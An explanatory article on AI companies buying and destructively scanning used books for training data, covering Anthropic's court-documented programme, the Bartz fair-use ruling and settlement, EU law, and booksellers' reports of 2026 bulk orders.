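# AI companies' bulk purchases of used books and their effects on the antiquarian trade and print heritage

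## The July 2026 reports and the used-book trade they concern

AI companies train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on enormous amounts of text, mostly from the internet but partly from printed books. In 2024 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, began buying used books, eventually by the million. Contractors cut off the spines, scanned the loose pages at high speed and sent the paper for recycling, a method known as destructive scanning. In 2026 second-hand booksellers in several countries reported large orders for obscure titles from buyers they did not know, and many concluded that AI companies were behind those orders too. In late July news reports treated Anthropic's programme, which had been documented in court, and the wider one that booksellers suspected as a single story, often with the word "rare" in the headline.

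A good example of that story is the Polish article *Papierowa wiedza znika w niszczarkach. Firmy AI usuwają książki z rynku* ("Paper knowledge is disappearing in shredders. AI companies are removing books from the market"). It was online by the evening of 27 July 2026 on Geekweek, the technology section of the web portal Interia. Krzysztof Sulikowski, who wrote it, reported that booksellers in Germany, Switzerland and Austria were seeing an unprecedented wave of bulk orders from technology companies and from intermediaries buying on their behalf. According to him, the buyers want non-fiction from the 1970s onward: scholarship, law, linguistics, economics and regional history. They usually take exactly one copy of a title, typically one that has sat on the shelf for years. He put the total at about 700,000 volumes bought in Germany alone and three million worldwide.

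The description of what the buyers want matches what at least one German dealer has told reporters. The totals are much less well supported. The article introduces them with *szacuje się* ("it is estimated"), without identifying who made the estimate, how, or for what period. A day later, Piwoński (2026) repeated the figure of three million in *Giganci AI masowo niszczą książki. Internet przestaje jej wystarczać* on the games site gram.pl, crediting Interia and using the same impersonal verb, so the two articles are not independent sources for the figure.

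Geekweek also stated as fact an AI connection that earlier reports had qualified. In June, the Swiss public broadcaster SRF reported that pallets of old books were leaving Europe for the United States. The summary of its *Jagd auf alte Bücher* described AI companies as "presumably" behind the shipments, although the headline omitted the adverb. On 4 July, three weeks before the Geekweek report, Spider's Web's *Masowo wykupują książki z antykwariatów. Trafią pod nóż* (2026) still presented the AI connection as something the sellers suspected.

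### How an old finding became a July story

In January 2026, the Washington Post had already reported the best-documented part of the story, a programme Anthropic called Project Panama, using documents unsealed in a copyright case. Literary Hub's *Anthropic didn’t want us to know* retold the story the following month, but it did not cause worldwide alarm.

According to *Cut Apart for AI Training* (2026), a long blog post by SmarterArticles, a federal judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026 to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors. The settlement concerns pirated e-books, not the books Anthropic bought, but it put the case back in the news. Around the same time, 404 Media, a US technology news site, reported on ISBNdb, which runs a large book database and offers to source printed books in bulk for AI developers. Coverage was spreading before any celebrity joined in. On 24 July,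 Cygan (2026), in *AI uczy się na starych książkach*, told Polish readers of books bought by the pallet and then ground up. Landymore (2026) followed on 25 July with *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models*.

An account on X then relayed 404 Media's report and drew a reply from Elon Musk. 张's *AI巨头成“焚书”祸首* (2026), published by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press, identifies the account as Hedgie. SmarterArticles dates the original post to 26 July, and *这次，马斯克都看不下去了* (2026), from 环球时报, known in English as the Global Times, dates Musk's statement to 27 July. Musk wrote that he had asked SpaceXAI, his AI company, to keep rare books in a library and to scan them without cutting the spines. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Hits AI Firms Destroying Books for Training Data* (2026) recast this request as a promise to scan "the hard way".

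Established news organisations confirm the exchange, which mattered because it spread the story further. The post passed on another outlet's reporting, and Musk's reply was a pledge about one company's future conduct, so neither is evidence of what any other company had bought. According to SmarterArticles, dozens of outlets had rewritten the story within seventy-two hours, many of them from one another. The blogger behind TechnoLlama, which covers technology and copyright law, had not seen so many angry reactions in years of writing about AI and copyright. By 6 August the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle was running a video for an international audience, *Why is Anthropic destroying millions of books* (Beierlein and Le Nguyen, 2026).

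The fact-checkers were slower and more careful. Anna Rascouët-Paz of Snopes, a US fact-checking site, read hundreds of pages of Anthropic's internal documents. Her article, which Faktyoxla republished, left open whether other AI companies had run similar projects and how rare a book has to be before Anthropic's phrase "less common" no longer covers it. The answer to the second question depends on which part of the book trade one has in mind.

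### Who sells used books

The larger companies in the trade handle cheap used books in bulk. They take in library discards, donations and unsold stock, identify each book by its barcode, price it with software, and pulp much of what doesn't sell. Better World Books, which resells books from libraries, shops and individuals, is one of them, and 张 cites the Washington Post's finding that it worked with Anthropic. Such a company already sells books without examining them, so an order for thousands of assorted titles is unusual only in size.

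A small general dealer, by contrast, may hold tens of thousands of titles, mostly in single copies. Much of this stock waits years for a customer who needs that particular book, taking up shelf space and tying up money. The 2026 buyers seem to have wanted this kind of stock. The German dealer Hennwack told Nasha Niva, a Belarusian news outlet, that its buyer was less interested in valuable rarities than in specialised works on subjects such as mechanical engineering and art history, apparently chose them from ready-made lists, and paid in advance. A dealer offered advance payment for slow-selling books has an obvious reason to ship them before asking questions.

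Antiquarian specialists sell few books, at high prices, to collectors and libraries, and they describe each copy individually, so bulk orders make no sense to them. Pieter de Vries, an antiquarian dealer in Haarlem, the Netherlands, told Fortune (2026) that he thought a request for some 3,000 titles was spam or phishing. According to SmarterArticles, the titles on the list were mostly academic books from 2020 and 2021, and his surprise is not evidence that anyone was after his rare books.

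Online marketplaces connect all of these sellers to the same buyers. On AbeBooks, which Amazon owns, and its independent competitor Biblio, thousands of dealers list their stock in one searchable catalogue. A buyer can search it using a list of ISBNs, the numbers that have identified most commercially published books since about 1970. The dealer receives an order, a payment and a delivery address. If the address belongs to an intermediary or a freight warehouse, the dealer doesn't learn where the book ends up, and if the buyer spreads the list over several hundred shops, each shop sees only a small part of it. Goldin (2026), in *Books Have Always Been Destroyed. But Never Like This*, argues that this kept the buying out of sight, since it looked like ordinary commerce from every angle. Buyers can also contact dealers directly. Newkey-Burden (2026), in *AI companies are destroying rare books*,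 describes a London rare-book seller who received two unusually large enquiries from anonymous email addresses.

### Used, out of print, scarce, antiquarian

Much of the confusion in the July coverage comes from four words that reporters used as if they meant the same thing.

A used book is any second-hand book, and most are common and cheap. A book is out of print when its publisher no longer sells it new, however many copies survive. A bestseller from 1985 can be out of print and still be common in charity shops. A scarce book is one of which few copies are for sale or known to exist, but it may have no monetary value if nobody wants to buy it. An antiquarian book is an old, scarce or collectible book that people value as an object as well as for its text.

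The categories overlap, but a claim about one does not necessarily hold for another. The OECD's *AI Companies Destroy Physical Books to Train Language Models*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, has a machine-written summary that groups "old, rare, and out-of-print books" as a single class of purchases. *Millions of books face destruction as AI companies race for training data* (Udinmwen, 2026), published on the technology site TechRadar, uses that headline in one place and the phrase "ultra-rare books" in another, but millions of ultra-rare books are unlikely to be on the open market. The English version of an early July report in the Serbian weekly Vreme begins with rare books vanishing from antique shops, then explains that the buyers mostly want professional literature from the 1970s.

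Translation probably made this worse. Many of the first reports were in German or Polish, where an *Antiquariat* or *antykwariat* is very often just a second-hand bookshop. The English translation "antiquarian bookseller" suggests a dealer in rare old books.

If buyers work from lists of ISBNs, as Hennwack and others believe, their orders will miss nearly everything printed before about 1970, including most of what antiquarian specialists sell. FlowingData quotes a bookseller who told 404 Media that the very large orders never included very rare books without ISBNs. Piper, in *What's Actually Being Lost When AI Destroys Books*, uses the same buying patterns to argue that the most prominent claim, that companies are seeking out irreplaceable rare books, is unproven and probably overstated.

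But an ISBN does not prove that a book is common. A regional history printed in 300 copies in 1982 has one, and so do many dissertations and conference volumes. Such books are neither the treasures nor the ordinary surplus pictured in the press, and they resemble the books that Geekweek and the German dealers describe. Anthropic's wording leaves room for them too. Holistic News' *AI Needs Human Words. So Companies Are Cutting Up Books* reports that the company denied buying "rare or antiquarian" books and distinguished these from "less common" titles. That statement could be true even if some scarce books have been cut up. Whether any have been depends on how many copies survive, which cannot be determined from headlines.

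### Why print, and how to scan it

AI developers want printed books mainly for text they cannot get elsewhere. ISBNdb, in a sales pitch quoted in the news.com.au story *AI labs buy, scan, shred millions of rare books*, offers two reasons: millions of valuable books have never been digitised, and print from before the era of language models is "structurally guaranteed" to be free of machine-written text. The second reason matters because ChatGPT's release in November 2022 filled the web with chatbot output, and developers worry that models trained on other models' writing get worse. The Jerusalem Post reports that ISBNdb recommends books published before 2022 for this reason. ISBNdb has a commercial interest, but its argument about dates is sound enough. Its argument about digitisation is weaker for some of the books, because academic publishers usually sell their recent titles as e-books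 too. For a list like the one de Vries received, "not digitised" may mean "not free to copy". Developers also want well-written text. Newkey-Burden cites a senior Anthropic executive's view that models learn to write well from books but learn "low-quality internet speak" from the internet.

In destructive scanning, an operator cuts off a book's spine with a guillotine or hydraulic cutter and may trim the loose leaves to fit the scanner. The stack goes into an automatic feeder, like the one on an office copier but much faster, and the scanner captures the pages. Software turns the images into a file with machine-readable text, and a recycling company takes the paper away. Verfassungsblog's *AI Is Eating the Book World* (2026) quotes the Washington Post's account of a document from the Anthropic case that describes the same sequence, including a machine that would "neatly cut" the books. Geekweek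 reports that such scanners process 80 to 120 pages a minute, so a 300-page book takes between two and a half and four minutes.

Non-destructive scanning leaves the binding intact. The book lies open in a cradle while a camera above it photographs the two facing pages, and a person or a robotic arm turns the leaf. Pages in a bound book curve towards the middle and cast a shadow there, so software has to flatten and clean the images before it can read the text reliably. The equipment costs more and the work is slow, but the book survives, and its owner can keep it, sell it or scan it again if the first scan turns out badly.

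The cost of scanning books without destroying them is less clear than either side of the July argument assumed. SmarterArticles cites published price guides that run from about ten cents to £1.50 a page, with destructive scanning near the bottom and bound-volume scanning near the top, and calls the difference a rounding error against a training budget in the billions. But for two million books of 300 pages each, the low price comes to $60 million and the high one to £900 million, a difference too large to dismiss even against such a budget. A customer that large would surely negotiate much lower prices, and Google photographed millions of library books for its book-search project without cutting them, so the slower method can work on a large scale. At anything near list prices, though, it would have cost a company many times more than destructive scanning.

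## What court records show about Anthropic's programme

The best evidence about destructive scanning comes from a lawsuit that was mainly about piracy, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. In August 2024 three authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, in San Francisco, for copying their books without permission. The suit brought the company's emails, chat messages, budgets and planning papers into the court file, and these showed that it had been buying and cutting up printed books as well as downloading pirated ones. Judge William Alsup's *Order on Fair Use* (2025) set out the main facts. Many details stayed hidden until January 2026, when Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who had the case by then, issued the *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026), which rejected many requests for secrecy.

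### From pirated files to printed books

According to Alsup, Anthropic's first books were pirated copies. Ben Mann, one of its founders, downloaded a collection of 196,640 in early 2021. That June he took at least five million more from Library Genesis (LibGen), a site that distributes books without permission. In July 2022 the company added at least two million copies from a similar source, the Pirate Library Mirror (PiLiMi). It later became "not so gung ho about" training on these files "for legal reasons", but it kept them.

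In February 2024 Anthropic hired Tom Turvey, the former head of partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. His job was to get "all the books in the world" while avoiding as much "legal/practice/business slog", in the words of chief executive Dario Amodei, as possible. That spring Turvey sent an email or two to major publishers about licensing books for training, then let the conversations lapse. Judge Alsup thought Turvey might have reached agreements if he had continued, since another technology company soon signed one with a major publisher. Turvey's team instead asked book distributors and retailers to sell it printed copies in bulk for a "research library".

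Anthropic had already bought and scanned millions of books when Alsup ruled in the programme's favour in June 2025, sixteen months after the company hired Turvey. The company had therefore taken a legal risk, and Literary Hub is wrong to describe the programme as exploiting a loophole that the ruling had opened.

### What Anthropic planned and bought

The Washington Post reported that an internal planning document described the programme, Project Panama, as "our effort to destructively scan all the books in the world." The document continues, "We don't want it to be known that we are working on this," a line Literary Hub also quotes. Some employees worried about how the destruction would look, and one exhibit in the case is an email about the public-relations risk.

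Hershberger (2026) writes in *Newly Released Documents Shed Light on Anthropic’s Plan to Scan Every Book* that the purpose was to teach Claude "how to write well". Alsup found that Anthropic prized books for the kind of writing "an editor would approve of". But style was only part of the purpose. Martínez-Olguín unsealed a passage in the authors' brief saying that fiction improves a model's prose and that books on mathematics and science improve its coding. She also unsealed the subject headings in the minutes of a meeting about acquiring content, which include consumer non-fiction, textbooks and religion. These categories are broad and don't suggest that Anthropic was looking for unusual books.

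The phrase "all the books in the world" also covered less than it seems to. The bookseller Scott Brown reports in *Thoughts on Bookselling in the Age of AI* that Anthropic's lawyers repeatedly defined a book as a written work with a 10- or 13-digit ISBN. That excludes nearly everything printed before about 1970, unless a publisher later reissued it. Lawyers choose definitions to limit what their client has to disclose, so the buyers may not have followed this one, but it fits the large resellers' barcode-based trade.

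Those resellers supplied most of the books. Brown names Better World Books, World of Books in the United Kingdom and Thrift Books. One court exhibit, a list of the remaining stock available from "BWB", supports the first of these. Literary Hub adds libraries and the Strand, a large New York bookshop, but neither Alsup's findings nor Brown's account confirms this. The other exhibits include an email to Oceano, a Mexican bookseller, and another about the cost of buying every book in LibGen, so Anthropic had at least considered paying for what it had pirated.

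The number of books Anthropic bought is less certain than the headlines suggest. Alsup wrote that it spent "many millions of dollars" on "millions of print books", often used. Literary Hub, following the Post, puts the spending at tens of millions. The most specific quantity comes from a proposal for scanning companies, in which Anthropic sought a vendor to convert between 500,000 and two million books over six months. This is probably the exhibit that Martínez-Olguín lists as a scanning proposal involving a company called Datamation. She ordered the release of its column of quantities but let Anthropic keep the prices secret. The proposal's figure is a plan for one contract, not a count of books destroyed or a total for the whole programme.

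Anthropic built its own catalogue of the scanned books but used only some of them for training. Alsup found that engineers had selected a different subset for each of two models, and that each subset was "just a fraction" of the total. The company meant to keep the rest indefinitely in case they proved useful, and its finance staff discussed treating the books as a capital asset. Many of the books Anthropic had cut up by mid-2025 may therefore not have been used to train any model by then.

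### The price of keeping the bindings

Brown quotes an internal explanation that "books will be cut to provide cost effective conversion." He objects that a company spending billions on data centres could have found "a few extra million" to scan the books without destroying them. That figure can be checked against the size of the vendor proposal.

Two million books of 300 pages each come to 600 million pages, so every extra cent per page adds $6 million. Brown's estimate therefore holds only if photographing a page in a bound book costs about a cent more than feeding a loose sheet through a scanner. The gap appears wider in the published price guides that SmarterArticles collected. The table gives the added cost for three possible price differences.

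| Extra price per page for keeping the binding | 500,000 books | Two million books |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $1.5 million | $6 million |
| 10 cents | $15 million | $60 million |
| $1 | $150 million | $600 million |

The bottom row is surely too high for so large an order. The top row is probably too low, since a person or machine has to turn every leaf. An extra ten cents a page would have cost up to $60 million, which is of the same order as the reported spending on the books. Anthropic could have afforded that, as it is 4% of what the company later agreed to pay over the pirated files.

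The deadline may have mattered as much as the price. Two million books in six months is about 15,000 every working day. At the scanner speeds that Geekweek reported, 600 million pages would require 80 to 120 machines running eight hours a day throughout that period. If a camera above a bound book captured ten pages a minute, a speed assumed only for comparison, the same job would require more than 950 cameras. Google worked at a comparable scale but had years to do it.

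### How the judge ruled

Buying a book does not give the buyer the right to copy it. Anthropic's defence was fair use, the US rule that allows some copying of copyrighted works without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. Anthropic asked Alsup to decide the question before trial and argued that all its copying had a single purpose, training. The authors replied that building a permanent library was a separate use that needed its own justification. Alsup agreed with them on that point and assessed the copies in three groups.

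| Factor | Copies used for training | Scans of purchased books | Pirated copies kept in the library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the use | Favours fair use | Strongly favours it | Against |
| Nature of the work | Against | Slightly against | Against |
| Amount copied | Favours fair use | Favours fair use | Against |
| Effect on the market | Favours fair use | Neutral | Against |
| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use |

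To train a model, Anthropic copied each selected book from the library, removed clutter such as page numbers, and converted the text into numbers that the model could process. For the purposes of his ruling, Alsup accepted the authors' claim that the finished model held a compressed copy of the text. He still called the use "exceedingly transformative", meaning that its purpose was very different from the books' original one. He compared it to people reading books and then writing their own. The authors feared a flood of competing works, but Alsup considered this no different from objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. An important factor in this part of the ruling was that the authors had not claimed that Claude reproduced their books for users.

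The pirated files got no such protection. Anthropic had kept them even after deciding never to train on some of them, and each one took the place of a copy it could have bought. Alsup ordered a trial on these files and the resulting damages. He wrote that buying a printed copy later would not excuse the earlier theft, though it might affect the amount of damages.

For the scanned books, Alsup relied on a narrower argument than the one Anthropic had offered. Section 109(a) of the Copyright Act lets the buyer of a printed copy keep it, sell it or throw it away without the author's consent, however many other copies exist. The authors could still challenge the scan, because it reproduced the text. Alsup answered that the scan had only replaced the paper copy. Anthropic had paid for one copy and ended with one, in a form that took up less space and was easier to search, and there was no evidence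 that it had shared the file outside the company.

Destroying the paper books helped Anthropic, because keeping them would have left the company with two copies where it had paid for one. Ropes & Gray's *From Books to Bots* (2025) also treats the destruction as a key consideration in the ruling.

### Whether the law requires destruction

Alsup's ruling does not establish that US copyright law forces AI companies to destroy the books they scan, although this claim is common in discussions of the story. He found the scanning "even more clearly transformative" than the copying in several older cases, and in some of those the courts had allowed the copying even though the originals survived. In the *Sony Betamax* case, the Supreme Court allowed people to record television programmes to watch later, and in the *Google Books* case, an appeals court allowed Google to scan books borrowed from libraries.

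In a supplemental brief filed a month before the ruling, Anthropic (2025) cited two decisions holding that mass digitisation by Google and university libraries was fair use. It also argued that it could in theory have borrowed books from a willing library, as Google had. In doing so, it described a lawful way to scan books without destroying them.

The ruling gives companies an incentive to destroy books after scanning them. A company that photographs its books and keeps the paper cannot use Alsup's argument that one copy replaced another. It would have to persuade a judge that the extra copy was fair for some other reason, such as training or search, and Alsup refused to treat Anthropic's permanent library as just part of training. Selling the scanned books or giving them to a library would probably be riskier, since the company would keep a copy of the text while someone else had the book.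 A cautious lawyer would tell a client to do what Anthropic did, because a judge has already approved it.

The documents that Brown quotes give cost as the reason Anthropic began cutting up books in 2024, although its lawyers may have foreseen the legal argument. The ruling more plausibly explains what came afterwards. In *Destructive scanning and the ‘fair use’ doctrine*, the copyright lecturer Mark Hyland (2026) suggests that it may be the real cause of the boom in second-hand sales. The timing fits, since Brown reports that demand spilled over beyond the mass resellers in the second half of 2025.

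### The settlement and the questions it left open

The two sides settled the claims over the pirated files before trial and asked the court to approve the settlement in September 2025. Anthropic would pay $1.5 billion plus interest, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), an announcement by Lieff Cabraser, one of the authors' law firms. The court gave final approval in July 2026. Rare Book Monthly's *Who Is Suddenly Buying Large Numbers of Old Books?* (2026) says at one point that Anthropic was "ordered to pay", but the company agreed to the sum.

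The settlement covers only downloads from LibGen and PiLiMi, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of $1.5 Billion Proposed Class Action Settlement*. The authors originally proposed a second group of claimants, whose books Anthropic bought, scanned and used in training, but Alsup's ruling removed the basis for paying them. An author whose book Anthropic cut up gets a share only if the company also pirated it from one of those two sites.

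The ruling is one trial judge's decision, and other judges can disagree with it. Alsup had to distinguish Anthropic's case from one in Delaware, where a judge had rejected fair use for an AI tool that found court opinions and competed with the service whose material had trained it. He would not approve copies that Anthropic's engineers had made from the library for purposes other than training, because the company had disclosed too little about them. His ruling also left authors free to sue if Claude began to reproduce their books for users, or if the scans led to further copying or distribution.

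Some of those questions may come up again soon. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Copyright Suits v. AI Cos* (2026), a map of US litigation, counted 113 suits in May 2026. In one of them, the academic publisher Cognella's *Complaint* (2026) accuses Anthropic of buying and scanning millions of physical books "without authorization", as well as of piracy. It also alleges that Claude's model contains near-verbatim copies of Cognella's works. Cognella chose to sue alone and wants a jury to set the damages. Alsup's reasoning on the scanning goes against Cognella, but a different judge or an appeals court might give less weight to the destruction of the paper copies.

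### The position in Europe

European Union law has no equivalent of fair use. A company may copy a protected work without permission only under one of a fixed list of exceptions, and a judge cannot add another even if a use seems reasonable. The relevant exception is Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which covers text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. The legal scholar Jannis Lennartz writes in the Verfassungsblog article that it is now generally accepted that AI training counts as data mining.

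The exception applies only if the copier has lawful access to the work and the rights holder has not opted out. New books often carry an opt-out notice near the front, but a book from 1985 doesn't, because neither the exception nor the technology existed then. Publishers can still opt out for books they have already sold, for example by public declaration. But some publishers of older books have closed, and many authors have died or have nobody to look after their rights. An old second-hand book may therefore be easier to use lawfully than a new one.

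Lennartz is less sure about "lawfully accessible". He thinks the wording of the directive and the German law based on it allow a broad reading, which would include any book that the company has bought. But he doubts whether that reading respects authors' fundamental rights. On his account, neither condition depends on what happens to the paper, so a company scanning in Europe would gain no obvious legal advantage from destroying it.

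Hyland finds it "entirely unsurprising" that most of the mass-ordered books seem to be going to the United States, given the fair-use rule there. The law is a plausible reason to ship books across the Atlantic before scanning them, but American companies might do so just because their contractors and machines are there. No court record shows a buyer choosing the destination on legal grounds.

### Rare books and the limits of the record

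An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that the company buys books through regular commercial markets and that none of its data acquisition programmes "acquire or destroy rare or antiquarian books" (Sataua, 2026, *This Dutch bookseller thought a request for 3,000 copies was ‘spam’*). The ISBN definition and the choice of suppliers make this credible for the great majority of its purchases, but it is harder to accept as a guarantee. The statement doesn't define "rare", and a buyer taking millions of books from companies that handle them by barcode would need a deliberate check to catch the few that hardly any library holds. There is no public evidence of whether Anthropic had such a check.

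A full list of the titles Anthropic bought would do much to show whether scarce books were among them. A researcher could look up each title in a union catalogue, which combines the holdings of many libraries, and see how many other copies remain. Anthropic catalogued its purchases, but the list is not public. The fair use order names only nine of the scanned books, all by the three plaintiffs, including Bartz's novel *The Lost Night* and Johnson's *The Feather Thief*, both from Penguin Random House. These books are hardly scarce, but they are in the order because their authors sued, so they reveal little about the millions of others. The settlement's list of works is no substitute, because it covers pirated downloads.

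The figures are also incomplete. Martínez-Olguín often released the unit of a number but kept the number itself sealed, so a reader may learn that Anthropic scanned "million" books but not how many million. She also let the company hide the prices and volumes for individual suppliers, so it is impossible to work out how much of their stock Anthropic scanned. An estimate of what Anthropic might spend on books stayed sealed because it concerned future spending. The spokesperson's use of the present tense suggests that the company was still buying books in July 2026, but doesn't show whether they were printed books or what happened to them.

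Anthropic was also the only defendant in *Bartz*. Brown writes that many other AI companies around the world are now following its plan, and he has sold four books to buyers he takes to be AI companies. He posted the books to warehouses in the middle of the United States and says he does not know for certain what happened to them after that. The *Bartz* documents cannot settle the question, because they cover only Anthropic's purchases and most of them predate the orders that surprised small booksellers.

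## Bulk orders reported by booksellers in 2025 and 2026

Small booksellers usually know little more than what a customer ordered, when, at what price and for which address, which is far less than the *Bartz* court file contains. Their accounts are good evidence that somebody was buying obscure books in large numbers, but much weaker evidence of what the books were for.

### How the demand reached smaller dealers

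The bulk orders seem to have begun in the United States. Brown, who dates the overflow from the mass resellers to the second half of 2025, learned of it from the blog of Chuck Roberts, owner of Wonder Book in Washington, DC. Roberts asked in one post, "Will we move a million books?" and in another called the orders "The Book Rush of '26". But Brown gives no date or quantity for any particular order in 2025, and the earliest month that other American sellers mention is January 2026.

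That month a much larger company, the US book wholesaler Ingram Content Group, wrote to its client publishers about a "growing trend in the wholesale book market", according to Publishers Weekly's *Ingram Offers to Not Sell Books to AI Companies* (2026). Ingram said that AI companies were buying physical copies to scan them. It could name both the kind of customer and the purpose, which hardly any second-hand dealer can do. But a wholesaler mostly handles books that publishers still sell new, so the letter doesn't help identify who wanted forty-year-old stock from small shops.

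By spring American sellers were sharing accounts of bulk orders online. On 19 May, Steiner (2026) collected their accounts in *Is Amazon Facilitating AI Destruction of Books?*, for a site that covers online selling. Many concerned Zoom Books, a Canadian company that resells and recycles used books and had been ordering through Amazon, AbeBooks and Alibris since the start of the year. One seller told Steiner that Zoom Books and a second company, CollegeBooksDirect, now accounted for more than half of all sales, most of them "obscure publications of extremely narrow interest". Another, posting on Reddit, described a large Zoom Books order of mostly foreign-language titles and, separately, a large number of automatic purchases through Alibris that had not slowed since January. Zoom Books was therefore not the only bulk buyer, although it later got most of the attention.

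Patrick Hempelmann, the owner of BMV Books in Toronto, told the Canadian broadcaster CBC that Zoom Books had begun placing bulk orders about six months earlier. MobileSyrup's *Canadian booksellers worry about AI book shredding amid ‘suspicious’ bulk orders*, which summarises the CBC report, describes the books as technical works with small print runs, such as old medical texts and graduate-level mathematics and physics. In California, the owner of Maxwell's House of Books began receiving unusually large orders from brokers and warehouses that had never bought from the shop, according to 10News' *La Mesa bookstore rejects large orders linked to AI companies*.

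### The night orders from Zoom Books

Michael Ströter, a retired German bookseller who once had a shop in Bielefeld and now sells old books online as a hobby, normally sells at most three books a day. At 2.53 a.m. on 30 April 2026 he received an order from Zoom Books, and more orders followed. In *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an article for the Berlin newspaper taz, Bergt (2026) asked why a company whose markets are the United States and Canada would want used, rather niche books in German.

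Other German dealers had the same experience. The one who spoke to SRF received massive orders from early May, always between three and five in the morning, and found colleagues describing identical orders in an online trade forum. In *Kaufen KI-Unternehmen deutsche Antiquariate leer?*, Tischer (2026) put the largest purchases at up to 1,000 books from a single dealer. The first order Matthias Wagner received in Berlin was for a 1980 biography of Bismarck. Later orders, some minutes apart, included a screenwriting guide and an illustrated book on birds of prey. Wagner would check the phone in the morning and think, "The robot had ordered again," as quoted in HEIST's *Is an Unknown AI Buying Up Rare Berlin Books, Then Destroying Them?* (2026).

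At the end of April, within days of Ströter's first order, Book Haven, a second-hand shop in Wellington, New Zealand, sold a couple of books to a Canadian company. The company then placed a rush of much larger orders. The shop's owner, Anne-Marie Thorby, told the public broadcaster RNZ that these orders included local histories, Māori language books, cookbooks, a tourist pamphlet on the Waitomo Caves and something on the local anglers' club, according to 1News' *Wellington second-hand bookstore’s mysterious orders* (2026).

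In Europe, the Spanish press covered the orders before the German press did. By 27 May the Spanish outlet Demócrata had reported that AI companies were using books that Zoom Books bought from Spanish dealers. On 30 May the Catalan broadcaster 3Cat described a sudden rise in sales with signs of automated mass buying, as summarised in Ground News' *Buying Old Books to Train an AI and Destroy Them* (2026). Swiss dealers were reporting similar orders by late June, according to Hubacher's *Rätsel um plötzliche Bücher-Bestellungen bei Antiquariaten* (2026).

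Tageblatt's *KI-Unternehmen bestellen massenweise antiquarische Bücher* (2026) reported in August that Hans Fellner, an online dealer in Luxembourg, had also received a night-time order in the spring, from a Canadian company with a delivery address in the United States. Nine out of ten of Fellner's orders are for one book, and Fellner turned this one down because it was such an odd mixture. In Australia, one order combined a soil-mechanics manual from the 1970s with a $9 book of poetry that had sat unsold for twenty years. The Next Web's *Booksellers fear their rarest books are being pulped to feed AI*, which retells the Guardian's reporting, names Zoom Books as the buyer in many of the Australian cases.

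The largest single order of known size went to Kennys, a bookshop in Galway, Ireland. According to *AI Is Buying Up Old Books*, Kennys called the order "bananas", and it included decades-old driving manuals. Hyland says that MW Books in nearby Claregalway also received bulk orders. By late August, The Spinoff's *How AI is coming for second-hand books* (2026) reported that booksellers in Wales, England and India had noticed something similar, and a South African dealer had written to Brown.

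The table puts the orders in approximate date order, with the quantities that sellers or reporters gave.

| When | Seller | Books ordered | Buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | BMV Books, Toronto | Bulk orders, no figure | Zoom Books |
| From 30 April | Michael Ströter, Germany | Several orders in one night | Zoom Books |
| From late April | Other German dealers | Up to 1,000 each | Zoom Books |
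| From late April | Book Haven, New Zealand | 71 in one order | A Canadian company |
| Spring | Hans Fellner, Luxembourg | 30 to 40 | A Canadian company |
| May | Matthias Wagner, Berlin | Repeated orders, no figure | Zoom Books |
| May | Delfina Manor, Australia | Three boxes | Zoom Books |
| By 19 May | Seller on Reddit | About 62 in one order | Zoom Books |
| 2026, month unclear | Maxwell's House of Books, California | 50 to 70 at a time | Unfamiliar brokers |
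| 2026, month unclear | Kennys, Ireland | 5,000 | Not named |
| Early August | Book Haven, New Zealand | 180, in ten orders on one day | A different company |

### What the buyers chose and where it went

Most of the books were specialised non-fiction that had failed to sell for years. The dealer in SRF's report said they were non-fiction from 1970 onward with ISBNs, and called them *Lagerleichen*, roughly "warehouse corpses". Thorby's buyer wanted ISBNs from the 1970s and 1980s. Brown quotes an American bookseller who said that 80% of the books they sold to bulk buyers had been listed for 15 or 20 years.

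The buyers were not strict about this, however. SRF itself mentions fiction among the purchases. The South African dealer sold volumes of Afrikaans poetry along with local and military history. Brown sold a first edition of *Tubby and the Poo-Bah*, a children's book in a series associated with Dr. Seuss; a manual on analysing metals; and two reference works on the languages of the Pacific and New Guinea. The mixture could have come from an ISBN list that nobody had sorted by subject, or from a program that buys any book meeting certain conditions.

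The time difference between Germany and Canada offers an innocent explanation for the hour of the orders, which dealers found sinister. MobileSyrup places Zoom Books in Pitt Meadows, British Columbia, which is nine hours behind Germany. If the orders came from there, Ströter's first one was sent at 5:53 p.m. local time, and the wave that arrived between 3 and 5 a.m. in Germany was sent between 6 and 8 p.m. The short gaps between orders suggest automation, which is unsurprising because the bigger companies in the trade already price their stock with software.

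Accounts agree that the books go to North America but differ on where they stop along the way. Wagner's books went to Chicago, and Thorby believed that the same buyer was sending books from New Zealand, India and Europe to one American warehouse. SRF's dealer mentioned a transit depot on the Czech-German border for orders from the European Union. Vreme summarises other outlets' reports that the books pass through temporary warehouses in Germany on their way to Canada and the United States. Hyland says that buyers increasingly use European addresses and then ship the books to America by the container.

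Shipping costs are a weaker argument against resale for the European orders than for those from New Zealand. Thorby reckoned that postage and tariffs could turn a $10 book into a $40 one, and concluded that nobody could resell it at a profit. That may well be true of books posted one at a time from Wellington. But a German dealer posting to a German warehouse charges domestic postage, and shipping a full container across the Atlantic costs much less per book than sending thousands of separate parcels.

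### How many books, and whether any shop sold out

The figures that Geekweek published in July without attribution, 700,000 books from Germany and three million worldwide, probably come from SRF's article. SRF had printed both five weeks earlier as the estimate of its German dealer. That dealer could see the orders to one business and read what colleagues wrote in a forum, but could not see Zoom Books' purchases as a whole. To reach 700,000, Zoom Books would have had to buy 1,000 books, the most that Tischer reports for any one dealer, from each of 700 German dealers. If the average purchase was 100 books, it would have needed 7,000 dealers. The Spinoff put the worldwide total only at "tens of thousands at least". Nobody outside the buying companies can do much to narrow the range between that and three million.

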